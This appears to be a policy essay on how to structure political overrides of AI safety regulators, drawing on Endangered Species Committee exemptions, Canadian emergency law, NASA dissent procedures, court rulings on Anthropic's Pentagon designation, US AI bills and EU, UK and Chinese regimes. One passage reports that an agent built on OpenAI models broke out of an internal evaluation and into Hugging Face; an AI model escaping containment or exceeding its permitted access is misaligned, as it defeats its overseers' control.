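US law forbids federal agencies to take actions likely to wipe out an endangered species. In 1978, after protections for a small fish delayed a dam in Tennessee, Congress created the Endangered Species Committee, which can exempt a project even if a species may go extinct. Six senior federal officials sit on it with representatives of the affected states, who share one vote. An exemption needs five of the seven votes. The committee must also find that the project has no reasonable alternative that would spare the species, that its benefits outweigh those of other options, and that it matters regionally or nationally.

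For decades the committee rarely used this power, granting one exemption in 1979 and another in 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee ("God Squad") Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026). In January 2025 President Trump ordered it to meet at least every three months, but it did not meet that year. *Panel last convened during Timber Wars exempts Gulf oil drilling* (Brown, 2026) dates the committee's last meeting before it exempted Gulf oil drilling to 1992.

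On 31 March 2026 the committee exempted oil and gas drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. The year before, government scientists had found that drilling without precautions could threaten the survival of the Rice's whale, of which about 50 remain. But they had also set out precautions, such as measures to stop ships from hitting whales, and companies were following them. The committee could therefore hardly have found that no reasonable alternative existed.

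The committee relied on another clause rather than on such a finding. Under that clause, it "shall" grant an exemption if the defense secretary finds it necessary for national security. Pete Hegseth made that finding, arguing that environmental lawsuits made it impossible for companies to plan and that lost oil production would help America's enemies. The members still voted, but the clause left them little to decide. Nilsen (2026) reported in *Trump’s ‘God Squad’ chose oil drilling over endangered species in the Gulf* that the exemption was the first on national-security grounds.

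Court challenges have not yet tested Hegseth's reason for the exemption. In June a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit over the scientists' assessment because the exemption had made it irrelevant, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge To Key ESA Decision* (2026). Another court dismissed three challenges to the exemption itself, ruling that only appeals courts could hear them. Environmental groups had already withdrawn from the appeals case, so the only challengers left in that case are oil and gas interests, who dispute whether the committee can attach protective conditions (Nossaman, *God Squad Litigation Update*, 2026). The environmental groups can still appeal the dismissals.

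A high threshold therefore works only if the law has no easier route to the same result. Who votes also matters. The president appoints all of this committee's members, including the states' representatives, according to Mondaq's *Invoking The "God Squad" In A National Energy Emergency* (2026). Requiring five votes from people who answer to one president may add little check on that president's decision. For an AI override, some votes should belong to legislators from other parties or to officials the president cannot dismiss.

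### Expiry dates and votes in parliament

The Gulf exemption covers existing leases and new ones issued through 2029. A lease can last about 40 years, so the exemption will probably outlast the war with Iran that Hegseth cited. An expiry date prevents this by making a government justify an emergency measure again, as Canada did when it limited the Chalk River law to 120 days.

Under Canada's Emergencies Act, a declaration of a public order emergency lapses after 30 days unless the government extends it, and the government must quickly ask both houses of parliament to confirm it. The government must also hold an inquiry afterwards. Canada used the act for the first time in February 2022, against truckers who were blocking central Ottawa and border crossings. The House of Commons confirmed the declaration a week later by 185 votes to 151. The government withdrew it two days after that, while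 the Senate was still debating. The inquiry concluded that the government had met the legal test, but in 2024 a federal judge ruled that it had not.

Renewal can become routine. Under the US National Emergencies Act, an emergency lasts a year, but the president can extend it without a vote in Congress. Presidents have renewed the 1979 emergency over Iran every year since. If a president vetoes a resolution to end an emergency, Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to overcome the veto. A political override of an AI safety regulator should therefore end unless legislators vote to continue it.

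Expiry works better for orders that block a model than for orders that release one. Customers can use a blocked model again once the order expires, but the expiry of a release order would not recall copies already made, so the vote has to come before the release.

### A protected route for dissent

The space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing seven astronauts, because foam had struck its wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. NASA later gave its engineering and safety specialists a chain of command separate from that of mission managers. It also created a formal dissent process in which an employee who disagrees with a decision and the person responsible for it jointly set out the facts and both positions. The employee can take the dispute up through the agency as far as its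 administrator.

In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, formally opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might break off again. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They recorded their objections but did not press them further, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle were damaged. Discovery flew safely that July, though one safe flight doesn't show that Griffin judged the risk correctly. The dissenters' careers didn't suffer, and Scolese became NASA's acting administrator in 2009.

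Both were senior officials, and a junior tester at an AI regulator might feel much less secure. NASA's process also ends with the agency's own head, so a similar process would be little use to a tester who thought the regulator's head had softened a finding to please a minister. The tester should be able to attach a dissent to the finding and send it to a legislative committee. A minister may quote one dissenter to make a nearly unanimous finding look doubtful, so the regulator should also report how many of the specialists who reviewed the model disagreed.

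### When the regulator misses its deadline

Under automatic release, as in the American AI Security Act, a model can go on the market if the regulator runs out of time. A minister who wants models released may not need to override the regulator, because leaving it short of staff can have the same effect. Developers also gain by submitting documents late or submitting more than the reviewers can read. If the regulator has the power to refuse, it may refuse on weak evidence just to prevent automatic release.

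Automatic refusal when a review is unfinished reverses these incentives. The developer has a strong incentive to help the regulator finish, but a minister who wants to block a model can withhold the resources the regulator needs instead of signing an order. The regulator can also avoid blame for a bad approval by never finishing the review.

Suppose a regulator receives 20 models a year but can review only 15, and one model in ten is unsafe. Automatically releasing the five unreviewed models would carry a 41 per cent chance of putting at least one unsafe model on the market. Automatically refusing them would probably keep at least four safe models off the market.

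From 1976, a company had to give the US Environmental Protection Agency 90 days' notice before making a new chemical, and could generally start if the agency took no action. In 2016 Congress reversed this default by requiring the agency to make a safety decision on every new chemical before production could start. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2023 that the agency had met the 90-day deadline in fewer than a tenth of reviews since 2017. The 2016 law also required more thorough reviews, so the change of default was not the only cause of the delays.

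Deadlines can distort reviews even when missing one has no automatic consequence. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that medicines the FDA approved just before its deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed the data.

An AI law could provide that, if the regulator misses its deadline, models above a set threshold of dangerous ability are automatically refused and the rest are automatically released. The clock should stop while a developer owes the regulator information. If the regulator is at fault for the delay, it could refund its fee and publish an explanation, as long as it has a reserve so that the refund doesn't pressure it to hurry.

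### What courts can check

Judges can punish a minister who ignores these rules, but two 2026 rulings on Anthropic show how much the outcome depends on the court. Although the rulings concerned what the Pentagon could buy, not whether the public could use a model, the deciding question in both was how much a minister has to show when claiming that national security is at stake.

After Anthropic refused to lift its limits on military use of its model, Claude, Hegseth publicly ordered his department on 27 February to designate the company a supply-chain risk. The department did so the following week under two laws, each of which required a written determination that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts.

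Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in August in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Hegseth had repeated the required words about less intrusive measures, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered any. The Pentagon's own regulations called for a risk assessment from its head of intelligence, but Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract with Anthropic, prepared it one business day after Hegseth's order. The Pentagon had earlier cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of checks, and it had no record of a supply-chain concern before March.

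Lin concluded that the reasons looked like a pretext for punishing a critic, and wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check". The day after the designation, Michael had written to Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal. The government argued that any procedural mistakes were harmless because Hegseth was committed to the decision. Lin replied that fuller information might have changed his mind.

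A month later, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's fear that Claude might not work as needed in a military operation, because Anthropic trains restrictions into it and it had sometimes refused government users' requests. The law let Hegseth delay notice to the company in an urgent case, and the judges thought prompt notice afterwards was fair enough.

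The law at issue in the California case covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a system. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reported that Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in the Washington case, thought even this broader law was meant for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for a US company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

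The courts also disagreed about missed procedural steps. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that, according to Anthropic's rehearing request, the Washington majority called them harmless because hearing from the company first would not have changed Hegseth's decision. On that reasoning, the required procedure matters less when a minister has firmly decided in advance. An AI law could prevent this by stating that an override has no effect without a published finding and written reasons.

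Temporary relief can matter more than the final judgment. Lin blocked one designation in California in March, within weeks of the lawsuit. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the other, weighing what it called the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military technology during a war. It did not issue its final ruling until late September. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government needed only one win to create risks for contractors that use Claude.

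That ruling may not last. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive. The government asked the court on 18 November to deny a rehearing, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

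Lin could see who had written the risk assessment and when without understanding how Claude works. Judges can also check whether a minister treated similar products alike, as in the Plan B ruling. They are less able to judge whether a jailbreak is dangerous. *On Crosswords and Jigsaw Puzzles* examines how likely judges are to form a reliable opinion of specialist evidence, and compares the EU's courts with the European Chemicals Agency's board of appeal, which has both technical and legal members. A similar board could hear technical disputes about AI models and leave questions of law to the courts.

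### An emergency procedure

The Atlantic Council has proposed requiring US officials to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before suspending a widely used model. Congressional committees would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the suspension would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The hypothetical timetable below adds the other rules. It starts at 9am on a Monday, when a minister learns that criminals may have bypassed the safeguards on a model the regulator has cleared.

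| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday, 9am | The minister asks the regulator for a finding. If waiting could let serious harm spread, the minister may pause the model for up to 48 hours. |
| Tuesday, 9am | The regulator publishes a short finding with any staff dissent. The sealed annex goes to the minister, cleared legislators and the court. |
| Wednesday, 9am | The minister publishes a signed order or the pause ends. The order describes the harm, explains why lesser measures would not work and answers the finding. |
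| Friday, 9am | Legislative committees have the minister's full evidence, and the regulator publishes its response to the order. |
| The following Wednesday | The minister replies to the regulator. A judge decides whether to suspend the order if the developer has asked for this. |
| Day 30 | The order expires unless the legislature votes to renew it on new evidence. |

If the regulator missed Tuesday's deadline, the minister could still sign an order, but it would last only seven days. A minister who had kept the regulator from finishing would gain a week at most.

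A minister who wanted to release a model that the regulator had refused, perhaps to help hospitals in an epidemic, would first need the consent of three-fifths of the legislature's members, so a governing party with a narrow majority could not approve the release alone. The model would stay on secure servers and only named users would have access, so that the government could still end the release.

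Under this timetable, CAISI would have published a finding on Fable 5 by the evening of 13 June, and Congress would have had Lutnick's evidence by 16 June. The expiry date would have made no difference, because Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days. But Lutnick could have avoided the procedure by using export law, just as Hegseth avoided the ordinary test for endangered species. The statute would therefore have to make this procedure the only lawful way for any department to suspend a model already on the market.

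## Who would decide under current AI laws and bills

Limiting every department's power to suspend AI models would require an act of Congress. As of early December 2026, none of the American bills and company proposals for controlling frontier models had become law. Federal oversight still relied mainly on the September accord, which AP describes as voluntary. The European Union and China have laws in force, but in both, the body that oversees general-purpose models answers to political leaders.

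### Six American proposals

Three of the main proposals, the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and a revised FRONTIER Act, would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published draft text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December. Representative Lori Trahan summarised the revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November but had not released its text a week later, Broadband Breakfast reported. The American AI Security Act, from the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, would assign reviews to the NSA instead. OpenAI published its own framework in June, and a draft bill by Anthropic leaked in October.

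| Proposal | Who tests | Who can stop a release | If officials do nothing | Who has to go to court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers (IVOs) | A Commerce regulator, by withholding approval | The model stays off the market | A developer that wants to overturn a refusal |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary | A model that meets federal standards can go out | A developer that wants to overturn a block |
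| Revised FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers (IVOs) | The Commerce Department, if a model is dangerous | The model can go out | A developer that wants to overturn a block |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | The NSA, through its recommendations | The model can go out after the deadline | A developer that rejects the recommendations |
| OpenAI's framework | CAISI | Nobody | The model can go out after the deadline | People the model has harmed |
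| Anthropic's leaked draft | Outside evaluators | A federal judge | The model can go out | The Commerce Department |

For the four bills, the last column reflects general American law, under which a company can usually ask a court to review a federal agency's final decision.

### Political control of the regulator

Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Under the SAFE draft, the government would set safety standards, and evaluators would test models both before companies used them internally and before public release. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

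All three leave the regulator inside a department whose secretary the president can dismiss at any time. Under the SAFE draft, the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. A secretary could block a model the evaluators had cleared, or decline to block one that met the written standards but still worried the evaluators. The federal standards would limit the choice not to block more than the choice to block.

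The FRONTIER Act would give most of the daily work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. According to Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), which covers the July version, this official would write the rules, receive incident reports, and license and oversee the IVOs. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation, and so could choose an ally. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the department's other under secretaries all need confirmation. The essay suggests that the exception is a drafting quirk, because an earlier version gave the same duties to CAISI's director, whom the secretary also appoints. Trahan could still add a confirmation requirement to the revised text.

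The July version let the secretary suspend or restrict a company's development work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* That test is narrower than the one Lutnick applied to Fable 5, where a possible diversion to foreign intelligence services was enough. But a secretary who could not meet the narrower test could still use export law.

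Under the American AI Security Act, Commerce would write the regulations with the Defense Department and the NSA. Developers would have to give the NSA their models, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. MeriTalk reported that Gottheimer argues outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The NSA has expertise in cyberattacks and foreign intelligence, the two fields that matter most here. But it is part of the Defense Department, which is still in court with Anthropic over the supply-chain designation that Secretary Pete Hegseth signed. An agency that works for Hegseth would therefore review Anthropic's models as well as those of a rival with a good Pentagon contract.

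The AI Kill Switch Act, which covers a later stage, would require the Department of Homeland Security to consult Commerce and intelligence officials before ordering a shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill's definitions would exclude that incident, because they cover only systems offered to outside customers and incidents outside structured testing. The agent used an unreleased model and broke out during an internal evaluation.

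### When the powers would begin

The SAFE draft would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. If a president signed it in March 2027, the standards and evaluators would be in place around September 2028. Until then, the secretary could halt a model without any federal standard to measure it against. Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the emergency authority as "targeted" and limited to a "serious and immediate danger", but for a year and a half one politician would largely decide what met that description. Congress could avoid this by making the power depend on a written finding from CAISI, which already tests models.

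### Courts and state governments

New legislation could make it easier for developers to challenge government decisions in court, even if it gave ministers more power. The export-control statute behind the Fable 5 letter exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law that lets judges strike down arbitrary agency decisions. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, but those cases are harder to win. The Act would ordinarily apply to orders under a new AI law, unless Congress wrote another exemption.

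Courts offer less help to people who think a model should not have been released. American judges generally refuse to hear cases from people who fear a future cyberattack, because they cannot yet show an injury. The SAFE draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so victims could sue afterwards. That liability might make a developer more careful about releasing a model that a lenient minister has approved.

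State governments are the other check on a federal official who does nothing. MONITOR, the SAFE draft and the revised FRONTIER Act would all leave stronger state laws in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas, and that Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not signed on to the revision. A state can act only if it learns of the danger, which again depends on publication. The SAFE sponsors promise more transparency from the companies, but that would not by itself require CAISI to publish its evaluators' findings.

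In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group ARI calls for public information about evaluations and their results, and a "fair and clearly defined procedure" for restricting a model. It argues that penalties must not depend on "political whims", but that government must keep the final authority to set and enforce standards. Both are possible if Congress writes the penalties into the statute and specifies when an agency must apply them. ARI wants the government to provide the testing at first because there is no market of private assessors yet.

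### What the companies have proposed

OpenAI's framework would require a CAISI evaluation before release but give CAISI no power to refuse. A minister would have no refusal to overturn, and could help a favoured company only by softening the evaluation report. Developers would publish their own safety reports and decide what to leave out to protect security and trade secrets. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that these exemptions could cover almost anything, and suggests that companies file a complete version with a regulator, which could check the omissions. It also notes that CAISI would develop its testing methods jointly with the firms it tests. The framework would also override state laws. If Congress passed that part before CAISI's methods were ready, nobody would be supervising the most serious risks.

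Anthropic has taken several positions in six months. In June it proposed testing modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse a release that failed. Under the bill its lobbyists circulated in the autumn, the Commerce Department could stop a model only by petitioning a federal court and making its own detailed case that the model was dangerous (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the evaluators who had tested the model.

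A serious argument for using a judge is that federal judges serve for life, whereas since Slaughter a president can probably dismiss the head of any agency that could refuse a release. If this rule had been in force in June, Lutnick would have had to show a court some evidence before Fable 5 went offline. Hashim sees the draft as a company's attempt to protect itself after a capricious government targeted it.

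The draft goes much further than that protection requires. It would direct the judge to consider the harm a halt would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model on sale. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode criticised this omission. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them or define a safe model. State legislatures and courts could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. The decision would be independent of politicians, but a judge with no technical training would have to weigh a government petition against a developer's experts, without any official standard and without giving the testers' finding special weight.

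Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, later said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline that returned to government blocking. According to the news site Common Dreams, it includes:

- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses one internally
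- independent testing, with government authority to block unsafe models
- outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's
- a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to build its successor
- safety thresholds that a company must meet before it goes further.

Covering internal use would close the gap left by rules that apply only at release. The outline does not specify which official would hold the blocking power or who could overrule that official. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI agreed with many of the ideas but said that the October draft was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported, and that it contained none of these measures. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project oppose approving models one at a time because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. They think government approval would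 let companies continue dangerous work while looking responsible.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, would permanently outlaw AI systems that surpass human intellectual abilities, so neither regulators nor ministers could approve them. It would also pause advanced AI development until Congress passed comprehensive rules.

### The president's signature

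From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 of 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate, by Lau and colleagues' count. They would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member voted, so Democrats would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump wrote in September that strong regulation would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", WLRN reported.

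A president has little reason to give up discretion over which models are released. A bill that gives the Commerce Secretary new powers may therefore be easier to pass than one that protects CAISI's findings from the secretary. Supporters of protecting the findings might do better to attach that protection to something the administration wants, such as more money for testing.

### Europe, Britain and China

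| Question | EU, general-purpose models | UK | China, public generative services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | The developer, and the AI Office if it chooses | The AI Security Institute, if the developer agrees | The developer, then the internet regulator |
| Who decides on release? | The developer | The developer | The internet regulator |
| Who can step in later? | The European Commission | No minister has a power made for this | The internet regulator and other authorities |
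| What does the public see? | A list of the riskiest models | Whatever the institute publishes | A list of registered services |
| What if a review is late? | The model can go out | The model can go out | The service has to wait |
| Who can go to court? | A developer, against a Commission decision | Nobody, as there is no approval to contest | A developer, in principle |

The EU's AI Act splits supervision between national authorities and the European Commission. National authorities oversee most AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, and Article 70 requires them to act "independently, impartially and without bias". This requirement is weaker than the one in EU data protection law, which also forbids supervisors to take instructions. The Commission has exclusive powers over general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, and exercises them through its AI Office. A national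 authority that suspects a problem with one of these models can ask the Commission to act.

The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any national government, so a French minister could not order the AI Office to spare a French developer. No similar rule separates the office from the commissioners, who are also trying to build up a European AI industry. The nuclear safety convention would not allow a reactor regulator to be under officials who also promote the nuclear industry.

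Developers do not need approval before releasing a model. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations carries systemic risk, and its developer must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal.

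A scientific panel of independent experts, who may not take instructions from anyone, can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The panel must set out the facts and its reasons. The Commission may then, but need not, demand documents, evaluate the model or place it in that category, and it must tell a board of national representatives about any measures it takes. The Commission has to give detailed reasons when it departs from the advice of its medicines experts, but Article 90 of the AI Act, which governs the alerts, does not require such reasons or the publication of alerts. A commissioner who feared a trade dispute with the United States could therefore leave a warning about an American model unanswered. Requiring the Commission to reply publicly within a short deadline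 would fix much of this without making the panel's view binding.

In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to amend the EU's AI Act. The amendments postpone many of the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later. They also give the AI Office supervision of many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions for fields such as policing and finance. This lets one specialist team supervise both the model and the product, but it also moves work from national authorities with a legal duty of independence to an office inside the European Commission.

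Britain's AI Security Institute has technical expertise but no statutory powers, and it tests models with developers' consent. Because it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the technology secretary could use an internal instruction to stop it from publishing, much as US officials reportedly did with CAISI. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the handful of companies building the most powerful models, but the government has not introduced a bill. After a parliamentary committee called for one in September 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*.

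Campaigners who want the institute set up in law could copy the rules for the Office for Budget Responsibility, which forecasts Britain's public finances. A 2011 act gives that office "complete discretion" in how it does its work and requires it to publish its forecasts. The chancellor needs the consent of a parliamentary committee to appoint or dismiss its leading members. Ministers still set taxes and spending, and can disagree with a forecast, but they cannot rewrite it. Similar rules would let the institute publish an unwelcome finding about a model while leaving the decision on release to ministers. The institute would also need a legal right to test models, because it depends on AI companies for access, whereas the office can get most of its figures from the government.

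China comes closest to requiring approval. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. The measures do not cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China.

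The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates generative AI services, also censors the internet and serves as the office of a Communist Party commission chaired by Xi Jinping. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. They also prohibit discrimination and violations of privacy. In 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials were testing companies' models with batches of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects and Xi.

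A technical standard from the same year sets numerical thresholds for these demands. A company must draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and refuse no more than 5 per cent of a set it ought to answer. Developers know the pass marks in advance, and the same marks apply to all of them. Anthropic and OpenAI had no such assurance in June. But political leaders chose what counts as an acceptable answer, and the public list shows only that a service is registered, so users cannot tell from it whether the regulator checked more closely for help with cyberattacks or for criticism of the party.
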